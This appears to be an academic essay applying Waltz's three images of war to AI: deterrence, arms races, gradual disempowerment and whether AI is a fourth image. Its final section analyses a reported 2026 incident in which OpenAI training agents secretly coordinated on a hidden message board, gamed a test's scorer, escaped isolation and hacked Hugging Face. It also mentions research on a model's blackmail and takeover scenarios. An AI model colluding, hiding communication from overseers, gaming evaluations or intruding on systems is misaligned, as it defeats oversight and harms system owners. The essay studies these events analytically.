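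Fearon starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Before 1945, a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make an invasion extremely dangerous even for the United States, and they would still do so if AI tripled the American economy.

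Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about what is at stake.

To escape this situation, a state with AGI would need to destroy all its enemy's nuclear forces or build an almost perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same time. If this required 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Back-up systems would improve the odds, but the attacker could not be sure by how much, because it could never rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy.

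The enemy would also respond. It could build decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or keep missile submarines in a large inland lake. It could counter a good missile defence with weapons that change course unpredictably, or by smuggling small nuclear devices into the other country, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon points out that no intelligence can predict a private coin toss without the information that determines how the coin lands, so a general who chose his plan by coin toss would be unpredictable until he gave the order.

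This argument against a quick conquest of a nuclear power is persuasive, but it applies only to the nine states that have nuclear weapons and perhaps their closest allies. It also depends on defenders adapting in time and on keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could bring costly and dangerous arms races. The break-ins of 2026 involved ordinary networks, but they suggest that governments should isolate nuclear command systems much more rigorously, as he recommends. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act as agents in their own right, so his argument concerns what states could do to each other with AI.

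His conclusion also allows that AI could greatly change the distribution of capabilities. But a nuclear state that fell behind would still be hard to conquer, so the ranking of the great powers would change without affecting which of them survived. Nuclear weapons already posed this difficulty for Waltz.

Fearon expects more trouble from individuals and small groups, which Waltz's theory does not count. AGI could help them make biological weapons or run propaganda campaigns that destroy trust in government. Destructive power would then spread far beyond the great powers, a change that could not be detected by counting great powers.

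### Beliefs about AI

A state may start a war over an AI advantage that doesn't exist. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close AGI really is. He focuses on preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop a rival's AI programme before it succeeds. Waltz's state A attacks its neighbour today out of the same fear of its future strength, though with AI that strength may be imaginary.

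Anarchy only partly explains why a state would attack a rival to stop it from gaining a lead in AI. The state fears that lead because nobody would protect it from a much stronger rival. But its leaders have to believe that the lead is coming, and that belief may rest on poor intelligence, a company's boasts or one adviser's enthusiasm. An investigator would need the first two images to explain why one government believed the forecast and another did not.

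Mueller adds that deterrence would have to fail before the fear led to war. A state can make its data centres harder to attack, though protecting so many targets is expensive. It can threaten retaliation, but such threats work badly against sabotage that nobody can trace. It can also reassure its rival that its lead would not be a threat, but this is difficult for a state that is visibly racing to win. Mueller also notes that China might prefer to let American firms make the breakthroughs and then put them to use faster, in which case it would have little reason to attack.

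Two other contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. A short race would shorten the period of doubt, as Kreps hopes, but only if rivals could see each other's progress, and racing gives them a reason to hide it. Brundage's argument doesn't depend on rivals being open, so it looks more robust.

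Arms control could reduce both dangers, but it would be hard to apply to AI, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the same collection. Civilian and military systems are so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. The cartel would depend on its members finding it worthwhile to stay, but it would not need a world government.

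### The functions of states

AI might also change what states do. If companies took over some traditional functions of states, as Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie imagined, the units of the system would no longer be alike.

In the 1990s, the political economist Susan Strange made a similar claim about globalisation, arguing that power had moved from states to markets and firms. Waltz replied that strong states intervene when they lose too much power, and that their firms hold the largest market shares. He added that western European governments controlled about a quarter of their people's income after the Second World War and more than half by 2000. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits his reply, since the company tried to limit what the state did and the state turned to other suppliers.

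A deeper change would require some states to stop providing their own defence and rely permanently on someone else's AI. Weak states already depend on stronger ones for protection, and Waltz regarded this as inequality of power, which his theory allows for. States that can avoid such dependence usually do, because a supplier can withdraw its help in a crisis. They would be much more willing to specialise if some authority could force suppliers to keep their promises, but the international system would then no longer be anarchic.

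### The end of anarchy

AI would transform the system in Waltz's strictest sense if it enabled one power to rule all the others. States could not then go to war as independent powers, because an authority would be able to stop them. Waltz wrote in 2000 that the sure way to abolish war is to abolish international politics.

A large lead would not be enough to end anarchy. In the same article he observed that no state since the Roman Empire had held as much power as the United States did, yet he still described the world as anarchic. To rule, a power would have to enforce its orders on states that refused them, including nuclear-armed ones. Fearon's argument applies even more strongly here, because such a power would have to overcome every nuclear state and keep them all disarmed. If Fearon is right, AI is unlikely to end anarchy by conquest.

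States might instead submit to a common authority by agreement, perhaps because they feared uncontrolled AI more than each other. Waltz's doubts about Rousseau's European federation would still apply, especially those about the force needed to hold such varied members together.

AI might make such force easier to maintain. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders, which gives even dictators a reason to keep many people content. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that automated security forces would weaken this check and that AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began. A world government with those tools might last much longer than earlier empires. Its subjects would also have no foreign power to help them and nowhere to escape to.

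Fearon thinks the prospect of unlimited power should discourage a race to build AGI. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it. The rational response, he argues, would be to try to stop the work everywhere, by force if necessary. He doesn't share the assumption that AGI's power would be unlimited, and makes the argument mainly to show where it leads.

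### Agent-agnostic processes

Competition could also lead to disaster even if every state remained independent and no AI intended harm. The AI researcher Andrew Critch develops this view in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

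Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says that "agent-agnostic" describes cases in which roles, such as producer and consumer, explain more than the particular agents who fill them. This goes beyond the one-agent test, which a risk passes if changing one agent makes little difference. Critch adds that something actively corrects an agent's deviation, as when a firm suffers in the market for refusing to automate.

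Critch's main example is the "production web". Companies adopt AI management software because firms without it fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another and replace their human workers, until they can operate without people. Few people object because goods are cheap. By the time everyone sees that the companies no longer serve human interests, they are too well defended and too necessary to stop, and they eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Critch also describes a version in which engineers are automated before managers and another in which banks keep up with the change, and both end the same way.

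In a second story, two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons, each hoping to deter an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, while in the other, human officers watch the results and have public orders to retaliate. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions and the resulting war kills everyone. The officers make no difference because they act on the same orders and the same false information as the automatic systems.

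Better detection systems would make this war less likely, and Critch accepts that one could call it an accident. But a malfunction would do far less damage between countries that had not threatened to annihilate each other. In Waltz's terms, the malfunction is the immediate cause. Mutual threats make it deadly, and the countries rely on threats because nobody else will protect them.

Critch regards explanations that focus on agents and those that focus on processes as complementary, like chemistry and biology. One remedy is to give every agent a strong preference against harming humanity, and another is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He thinks both may be necessary.

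His own examples show that "whatever any agent wants" is true only in the sense that no single agent's wants would change the outcome. The walkers reach the restaurant because most of them want dinner. Firms automate because their owners want profits and fear bankruptcy. If enough walkers or owners wanted something else, the process would stop, so agents' goals are still part of the explanation.

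A related objection is that the production web seems to require badly aligned AI as well as competition. An automated company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be as efficient as its rivals and join the same trade, but it would presumably stop before making the planet uninhabitable for them. Critch also describes the companies' true objectives as opaque. Competition might still do the damage without badly aligned AI, since each company could serve its own shareholders while polluting everybody's air, as in Waltz's example of the two tariffs. Faithful AI advisers would foresee the danger, but their clients would still need a way to bind one another.

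Waltz's argument from constancy also applies here. Firms and states have competed for centuries, with both good and terrible results, so competition alone cannot explain why AI would end in catastrophe. To explain that, one has to show that AI makes competition more intense or removes something that used to restrain it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well because they depend on human participation. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives even harsh rulers a reason to look after some of them. If AI does the work, that reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

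Competition could cause people to lose control to AI without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind a rival that automates. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that those who automate will eventually displace those who resist. Aligning each AI system with its operator's wishes would not prevent this, because each could carry out its instructions faithfully while people as a whole lost control.

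The most important part of this argument for the causes of war is that pressure between states could change them internally. A government that replaced taxpayers and soldiers with machines to keep up with its rivals would also free itself from the restraint that Kant expected citizens to provide. A resulting war might seem to have a second-image cause, a reckless regime, even though competition between states had helped make the regime reckless.

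The idea that competition eliminates those who resist also resembles Waltz's theory. He expected states that ignored the pressures of structure to suffer for it, though he did not think structure forced them to behave in a particular way. Such competition is much more severe among firms, which go bankrupt every day, than among states, which rarely disappear. Fearon's argument suggests that a nuclear-armed state could automate slowly, grow poorer than its rivals and still survive. North Korea, for example, has been falling behind for decades. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and leaders may automate to preserve their influence even when their country's survival is not at risk.

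The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) raises a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that stories of gradual disempowerment treat technology as if it developed by its own logic while society slid towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, they include feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protest movements and changes of opinion. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps well before the most advanced systems arrive, because people react to what they believe is coming.

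The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, including regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms that favour human control, but they expect competition to wear most of it down. They give reasons for this but little evidence of how strong the competitive pressure would be compared with an angry electorate. Jedlička shows that people have often resisted or redirected technologies, but this does not establish that they can do so when a rival country gains from their restraint. Opposition could also make war more likely if a government facing unrest at home looked for an enemy abroad, as Bodin advised.

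If one country limits AI on its own, the most powerful economies may end up belonging to the states whose people have the least control. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think such limits can work only with international coordination. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences because both feared where a race would lead. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Fearon suggests that the withdrawal contributed to Russia's development of new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile defence could stop.

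## The case for adding a fourth image

Waltz drew up his scheme in the 1950s, when only people and their organisations made decisions. Placing AI among individuals, states or features of the international system assumes that the scheme is still complete. Coker (2018), in *Still 'the human thing'?*, questions that assumption and asks whether AI should count as a "Fourth Image". The article grew out of his 2017 Kenneth N. Waltz lecture at Aberystwyth University, and its title comes from Thucydides, who called war "the human thing".

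### Human nature since 1959

Coker thinks Waltz's first image, like a photograph, froze human nature as people understood it in 1959. People then believed, he says, that only humans could play chess, fly a plane or compose music. Machines have since done all three, and science has explained much more about emotion and moral judgement. He agrees with the philosopher Richard Rorty that "human" names an unfinished project rather than a fixed essence.

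This misses most of what Waltz wrote about the first image. The pessimists he discussed blamed war on selfishness, passion and sin, which a computer's victory at chess does not reduce. Coker also confuses a change in human nature since 1959 with a better understanding of it. Only a change in human nature itself could help explain why wars come and go, and so answer Waltz's argument that a constant cannot explain that variation. Coker's examples of technology altering the people who fight, such as brain implants for soldiers, are more relevant. He reports that drone operators already have their brain rhythms and heart rates monitored, and that a pilot who seems stressed may lose control of the aircraft to someone else.

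Coker also asks what makes war human, using four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen posed about animal behaviour: how it began, what keeps it going, how it developed and what function it serves. Coker applies them to people's willingness to die for territory. It began with the defence of scarce resources. Stories and myths keep it going, and it grew from loyalty to a tribe into loyalty to a nation. The poet Edward Thomas, when asked why he had enlisted in the First World War, picked up a handful of English soil and replied, "literally for this".

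An AI would have no ancestral land and no evolutionary history of defending it, so Tinbergen's questions about why it fights would have different answers. This is a good reason not to treat AI as just another human being, but a weaker reason to take it out of the first image. Coker himself mentions that Spinoza, one of Waltz's first-image pessimists, thought all individual things strive to preserve themselves, and a machine could be one of those things.

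### Tools, animals and agency

In *Of Parts and Wholes*, Cudworth and Hobden call for a "posthuman" study of international relations that no longer treats humans as the only agents. Coker credits them with criticising Waltz for overlooking both animals and how much tools add to human agency. But they mention Waltz's three levels only in passing, and they are criticising the human-centred outlook of the whole discipline. Coker's own criticism is that Waltz believed to the end of his life that people's fate depends mainly on their relations with one another rather than with technology. Coker does not think that Waltz neglected technology.

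Coker draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who counts anything as an actor if it makes a difference to what others do. Driving in a nail is a different activity without a hammer, and so is running a company without bookkeeping. A tool needs no intentions to count as an actor, and Latour does not claim that it produces the action by itself, only that it may permit, encourage or block it. Horses made this kind of difference to armies. Germany mobilised 1.8 million of them in the First World War and 2.7 million in the Second, and Coker puts the losses at about two-thirds. He doesn't regard horses as agents in the way people are, but they greatly extended what people could do.

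Latour's test can help historians notice causes that are easy to overlook, but it is too broad to justify a separate image for AI, because horses, hammers and the railway timetables of 1914 also pass it. *AI as a Political Artefact* calls AI an "actant", a term from Latour's theory, since scholars of international relations usually reserve "actor" for bodies such as states and firms.

Cudworth and Hobden also find Latour's idea too broad, and divide agency into three kinds. Beings with reproductive agency keep existing social arrangements going by acting within them. Those with transformative agency struggle to change who gets what. Those with affective agency alter the conditions in which others act, as a pandemic does. AI could have any of these. A program that runs an army's supplies helps keep the army going, an AI that demanded property rights would be trying to transform society, and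 AI that exposed submarines would change the conditions for every nuclear power. So this scheme would also place AI in several categories.

In a later survey, *Are we Posthuman yet?*, Cudworth and Hobden are more cautious still. They point out that a person can favour gun control without thinking that guns and people are equally responsible for shootings. They add that AI consists of machines and software created by human labour, and so does not exist as an autonomous entity.

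Their survey also describes a study that makes a better case for technology as a cause. Jonathan Austin compared Argentina's "death flights" of the 1970s and 1980s, in which the military threw prisoners from aircraft, with the flights on which the United States secretly moved terrorism suspects. He attributes the differences to the aircraft rather than the type of regime, since the American aircraft were safer and could fly further. Yet even if he is right, the aircraft mattered because they changed what each government could do, and Waltz already counted such capabilities among the attributes of states.

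### Machines that refuse to fight

Coker never settles whether AI is a fourth image. He doubts that the machines of 2017 understood anything, and warns that people may hand life-and-death decisions to systems much less intelligent than themselves. He then imagines machines far more intelligent than people. The physicist Paul Davies has suggested that robots from an old alien civilisation might have lost interest in planets and settled in deep space to prove theorems. Coker writes that our own killer machines might "simply go on strike and take us out of the war business". In that case there would be no fourth image through which to study the causes of war.

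A strike by intelligent machines seems unlikely to end war. People fought for thousands of years without such machines, and a government whose weapons refused to fight could go back to simpler ones. To end war, the machines would also have to stop humans from fighting. Machines able to do that would be an authority above states, so their strike would have abolished international anarchy.

Coker ends with the opposite fear, that machines will copy us, conclude that war is what humans do, and help us wage it more effectively. Anthropic's research on blackmail makes this the more plausible of his two endings, because the researchers traced their model's misconduct partly to expectations it had picked up from human writing. But an aggressive disposition is a first-image cause even if an AI learned it from people.

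### Erskine's three kinds of moral agent

The political theorist Toni Erskine proposed in 2024 that world politics might one day contain three kinds of moral agent. Flesh-and-blood agents are individual people, institutional agents are organisations such as states and firms, and synthetic agents would be machines. *Moral Agents, ‘Living Machines’, but Not People* (2026), a conference paper, uses the same division to argue that states can be agents without resembling people in every respect.

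Erskine defines a moral agent as something to which we can sensibly assign duties and blame. It must be able to understand moral requirements, weigh its reasons for acting and the likely results, and act on its conclusions. It does not need consciousness or emotions, since states have neither. To qualify, a machine would need what she calls reflexive autonomy, the ability to evaluate and revise its own programming and to act for reasons of its own. The Phalanx, a naval defence system, can find, track and destroy a target without human help, but it cannot evaluate whether it should. Erskine concluded that no existing machine met the condition and that all were tools of people and institutions.

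The line has since become harder to draw. Newer agents revise their own plans, and some have pursued aims that their makers never intended. But a system that acquired an aim by accident in training did not adopt it after reflection, so Erskine's conclusion may still hold. Her standard seems stricter for machines than for people, though. She accepts that humans count as moral agents despite their limited rationality and independence, and no human can rewrite the genes and upbringing that formed their character.

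A machine can cause a war without being a moral agent, just as a drought may help to start one without being to blame. If an autonomous border-defence system fires first, its disposition may explain the war even though all the blame belongs to the ministry that installed it. Conversely, citizens who vote and march against a war are moral agents but do not cause it.

Erskine's distinction matters more directly when people get it wrong. She describes a test of a mine-clearing robot, built like a stick insect, that lost a leg each time it set off a mine. It kept dragging itself forward until it had only one leg left, when the colonel in charge stopped the test as inhumane. If an officer can believe that such a simple machine suffers, it is more plausible that leaders will shift responsibility onto an AI adviser, which is a second-image danger.

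She also expects synthetic agents to lack some human motives for restraint. Soldiers may spare prisoners partly in the hope that the enemy will do the same, but a machine that cannot suffer would gain nothing from such mercy. This argument seems too hasty, because reciprocity requires only that each side has something to lose. An AI that depended on a few data centres would have a reason to spare the enemy's power stations if the enemy spared its own.

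### A fourth societal actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, count four actors in society: People, the State, Enterprises and a subset of AI systems. They count an AI system as an actor if others must adapt their behaviour to it, must treat its outputs as decisions that require a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They do not claim that such a system is a person or has a mind. They argue that when a bank freezes an account because fraud-detection software has flagged it, the bank is responding to another actor. A market does not qualify, however much it influences people, because it has no definite boundaries and makes no decisions that anyone can attribute to it.

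By this test, the same system can be an actor for one party and a tool for another. A bank's customer cannot override its fraud software, but the bank can replace it. The Pentagon thought it could remove Claude within 180 days, which suggests that Claude was still a tool for the department. A model could become an actor for an army that rebuilt its procedures around it and trained its staff to depend on it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues expect this kind of dependence to make AI systems hard to remove, and their test is a good way to detect it.

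Their list omits the international system. They assign international bodies to whichever of the other actors funds them or holds them to account. Waltz had no separate image for enterprises and did not need one, because a new kind of actor, whether an enterprise or an AI, does not by itself create a new level at which war can be caused.

Their remedy is a system of checks and balances among the four actors, modelled on constitutional government. They limit it to liberal democracies with market economies because it needs a political order that can distribute power. States have no such order above them, so the remedy would not apply to relations between states, where war originates according to Waltz's third image.

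### What a fourth image would have to explain

Suppose two crises involved people and machines of the same character, states with the same internal make-up, and the same conditions between those states, but only one crisis led to war. If the difference was not due to chance, its cause would be a candidate for a fourth image. Nobody has yet identified such a cause.

Unexpected behaviour by AI would not be enough to justify a fourth image. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulated nuclear crises and found that the same structural conditions produced radically different outcomes depending on which language models were playing. This is a problem for purely structural explanations of conflict, but differences between players belong to the first image.

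*War Becoming Phantasmal* considers another possibility, that wars might exceed human comprehension and even take place without our knowledge. We might never discover what caused them, but the cause could still lie in the AI systems' goals or in the absence of anyone to keep the peace between them. If AI systems formed powers of their own, Waltz's scheme might apply again, to individual systems, the organisations they built and the relations between those organisations.

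Sometimes the cause seems to lie in a combination of people and machines. Lauren Wilcox, whose work Cudworth and Hobden summarise, studied a drone attack on unarmed Afghan civilians who had stopped to pray. She traces the attack to data that marked patterns of life as suspicious, the crew's reading of harmless actions on video as hostile, and their fear for the troops on the ground. Correcting any one of these might not have prevented the attack. But Waltz never required a war to have only one cause, and how an armed force combines its people, data and machines is part of its internal make-up.

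Technology that all states share is harder to place. Snyder's structural modifiers could be called a fourth image, but it would be an image of technology in general, including railways and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Coker notes that states could not govern without writing and counting, and that the telegraph and radio helped to create the first worldwide political system. If technology shapes people, states and the system alike, as his own examples suggest, we have reason to revise all three images before adding another.

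AI challenges one assumption behind Waltz's scheme, that each individual belongs to one state and acts from within it. Two rival governments could use the same model to interpret radar signals, and a single flaw might lead both to expect an attack. Rival states have shared mistaken beliefs before, as when several European general staffs had an exaggerated faith in the offensive before 1914. But those generals were different people who could come to disagree, whereas identical copies of a model would start with the same flaw. If war followed, the explanation would still belong to the first image because it traces the war to a disposition. However, the first image does not settle whether that disposition belongs to one individual serving two governments or to two individuals who are alike.

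## Do many copies and agents count as one actor?

Anyone who blames a war on an AI's disposition, or wants to bargain with an AI as states bargain with each other, has to say what counts as that AI. A human leader is easy to identify because a person has one body, one memory and one character. But a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each with its own memory, and can set them to work together or separately. "The AI" might mean one running copy, all copies of the model, a team of agents, or the model together with the firm that runs it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available case for comparing these meanings because it involved all four.

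### The message board

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events to May, when an agent in training left a note in an internal software store to ask whether others had found a missing file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation. Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own, and the store became a message board. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store after an outage, and the rebuild happened to wipe the board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

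The agents were taking a very difficult test of hacking skill. They used the board to share discoveries, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. No human told them to do this. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July.

Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected to find a few separate escapes, or perhaps one agent with several helpers. She and her colleagues instead found that agents OpenAI had started separately had exchanged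 over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

### Four possible boundaries

The narrowest boundary is a single running copy, or instance. Newport explains in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* that an agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step, carries out that step and adds the result to its record. Two agents that use the same model therefore begin to differ as soon as their records do. This boundary works well for identifying which agent did a particular thing, such as first finding a way into Hugging Face, but badly for explaining the whole campaign, because the projects outlasted the agents that started them. The agent that set up the new board passed its work to another agent, which had the same task but a larger budget and later directed much of the cheating.

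Treating all copies of a model as one actor suits a first-image explanation, since the copies share a disposition and a developer can retrain them together. But the copies did not act together in July. Only 1,196 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI ran that month found the board, according to *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026). Some agents that found it refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical". An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The group that attacked Hugging Face thus excluded most copies of the main model and included copies of a different one.

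A model and its firm can be counted as one actor when the model carries out the firm's policy, as Claude might have done if it had declined an army officer's task. Many agents and the person or group using them as an instrument can also be counted as one actor. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could manipulate beliefs across whole populations. If a government ran such a campaign, the government would be the actor however many agents it used. But in July, OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI. The firm was responsible for the harm, much as a bank may be responsible for what its employees steal from customers, but it did not share the agents' aim.

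The remaining candidate, a team of agents, comes closest to describing what attacked Hugging Face. But agents joined, left and reached the end of their runs, so there was no fixed list of members, and something other than membership has to make a team one actor.

### Group agency

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a firm or a state can literally be an agent. List told the AI researcher Matija Franklin in an interview (*Q&A*, Franklin and Rachman 2026) that an agent must represent its environment in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its environment in pursuit of them. A crowd moving through a square does not meet these conditions, even if it forms patterns that nobody planned.

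A group that meets these conditions also needs reasonably consistent views, and voting does not always produce them. Suppose three ministers must decide whether to attack a neighbour. They agree they should attack if and only if the neighbour is preparing an invasion and an early strike would stop it.

| | Is the neighbour preparing an invasion? | Would a strike stop it? | Should we attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
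| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister is consistent. A accepts both conditions and favours attacking, while B and C each reject one condition and oppose attacking. Yet the cabinet as a whole believes that an invasion is coming, that a strike would stop it, and that it should not strike. Together, these beliefs contradict the rule that all three accept.

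Replacing majority voting with a cleverer rule does not remove the problem. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee complete and consistent group views if it counts all members equally, accepts any consistent set of opinions from them, and decides each question by the same method, using only their answers to that question. To guarantee such views, a group has to give up one of these features. The cabinet could vote only on the two conditions and accept the conclusion that follows from them, but it would then go to war although two of its three ministers were against it.

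This is why List and Pettit think a group agent is more than its members. If the cabinet goes to war on this basis, the decision to attack belongs to the cabinet, and an investigator could not discover it by counting how many ministers favoured attacking. Agents with excellent judgement could likewise form a group that does what most of them think is wrong.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt made the bolder claim that states "are people too". He noted that everyone explains international politics by what states want and believe, and that these explanations often succeed. He argued that this success would be hard to understand if states did not really have purposes. A state's purposes also survive the replacement of everyone who works for it, so they cannot simply be the purposes of those people.

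Wendt was less sure how far the comparison with people went. As *Moral Agents, 'Living Machines', but Not People* recounts, he worried in 2004 that without an account of collective consciousness, his theory made the state only an "impoverished and truncated" kind of person. This worry matters little for explaining wars. If purposes are enough to make a state an actor, a group of AI agents could be one too, whether or not anything in it is conscious. But by Wendt's argument from successful explanation, the group would count as one actor only if treating it as one predicted its behaviour better than treating its members separately.

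### What List says about AI swarms

List regards corporations and churches as the first artificial agents, and AI systems as new ones. He thinks the long experience of regulating corporations offers a template for AI, though not all of it will carry over. When a company causes harm and nobody in it is individually to blame, the law can hold the company itself liable and make it pay. A similar "responsibility gap" can open when an AI system causes harm, but it is less clear how to punish the system, because most AI systems have no assets for a court to take.

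Franklin asked List whether the year's incidents were early signs of group agency or still the work of collections of individual agents. List called them scary for society and fascinating to study. He then described a different way a group can outperform its members. In the 1990s, the political scientist Nicholas Miller took students' multiple-choice exams and invented an extra student who always gave the class's most common answer. This imaginary student did much better on average than the real ones.

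Condorcet's jury theorem shows why independent errors matter when a group votes. If 11 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 people, the figure is about 98 per cent. Copies of one model would gain less from voting, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

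Miller's imaginary student has high marks but no goals, so a group can be very capable without being an agent. A collection of AIs does not become one actor by solving a problem that no single AI could solve. The July agents are a harder case because they did more than pool answers.

### One actor, several, or a faulty environment

There is a strong case for treating the July agents as one actor. They divided the work, with some looking for weaknesses, others looking for passwords, and others coordinating. When one agent asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared the next step, others reasoned that they should wait for its signal. Cotra reports that agents often risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn something, and that several volunteers ended their runs early. Leech and Fraser add that the group had its own dialect and a hierarchy based on merit. In *I study tribal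 psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, the psychologist Michael Morris (2026) suggests that such agents may be forming tribes rather than swarms.

The agents even had a rudimentary decision procedure. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access and invited the team to consent or veto, and another agent vetoed it. If any member can block a proposal, a group whose members each hold consistent views never adopts contradictory ones, but it leaves many questions undecided.

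However, the agents often failed to act as one. Some ignored requests to pause and blocked others' work, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Many also had their own reason to cooperate. According to Greenblatt, agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Every agent faced the same scorer, so each could gain from what the others found.

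*AI: the swarm is here*, an essay on the incident, also makes a case for blaming the environment. It argues that the agents needed no central mind or commander because the board let all of them use what one discovered. The essay is right about the board, but it understates the role of the agent that directed much of the cheating. In any case, List's conditions don't require a central mind. No single employee knows everything a large company knows, and much of what the company knows is in its files. The board might have served the agents as those files serve a company.

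OpenAI's findings give more direct support for blaming the environment. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also not applied the monitoring and other safeguards it uses for its public products. In a later experiment, models in the public version's setup were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

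Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, develop the environmental explanation into a general theory. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a full catch. Nobody punishes the ten, so fewer boats will turn back next time. Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning each agent separately. They add that no environment will contain only well-behaved agents.

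The boats resemble Rousseau's hunters, and Bariach and Law accordingly propose a third-image remedy. They want developers to invest as much in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves. But the ten boats compete and never communicate, whereas the July agents helped each other and sometimes gave up their own chances of success. The fishing story is therefore a good model for a market of rival agents but a poor one for the attack on Hugging Face.

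Bariach and Law also draw on Thomas Hobbes, who compared the state to an artificial man. Hobbes thought a multitude becomes one person when a single representative acts for all of it. The July agents had no such representative. They also failed the test Waltz took from Rousseau, since neither loyalty nor an established power ensured that they all stood by a common decision. They could pursue a goal together for several days, which gave them some group agency, but they were far from a unit in Waltz's sense.

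Even if the agents count as a partial group agent, their environment was still a cause of what they did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends tracing incidents to a chain of causes that includes both the training that predisposes an agent to misbehave and the external conditions it meets. In July, the shared store and the missing safeguards allowed a group to form, which Waltz would call a permissive cause. The agents' readiness to cheat gave the group a purpose, which he would call an immediate cause.

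### Does it matter how the AIs are organised?

Goldstein claims that his bargaining model holds no matter how the AIs are organised. But the model assumes that there are two sides, each of which has a minimum it will accept and can make its members keep a deal.

Suppose a war between humanity and a united AI side would be an even fight and would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake. The AI side would accept 0.4 of the resources to avoid war, and humanity would concede up to 0.6. Now divide the AI side into five groups, any of which could start a war that drew in the others. If each group expects an equal share of the AIs' winnings, it will accept 0.08, and the total is still 0.4. But each group might believe that it would dominate the others after a victory, and so demand 0.15. Their demands would then total 0.75, which is more than humanity would concede, and war could follow even if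 everyone agreed on the odds of the AIs beating humanity.

Division might also make war less likely. AIs that blocked each other's work, as some did in July, would fight less effectively. If their chance of winning fell to 20 per cent, a united demand would fall to 0.16. Humans might also reach separate deals with some of the groups. How the AIs are organised affects whether a peaceful bargain exists and who could agree to it, so Goldstein's claim is too strong.

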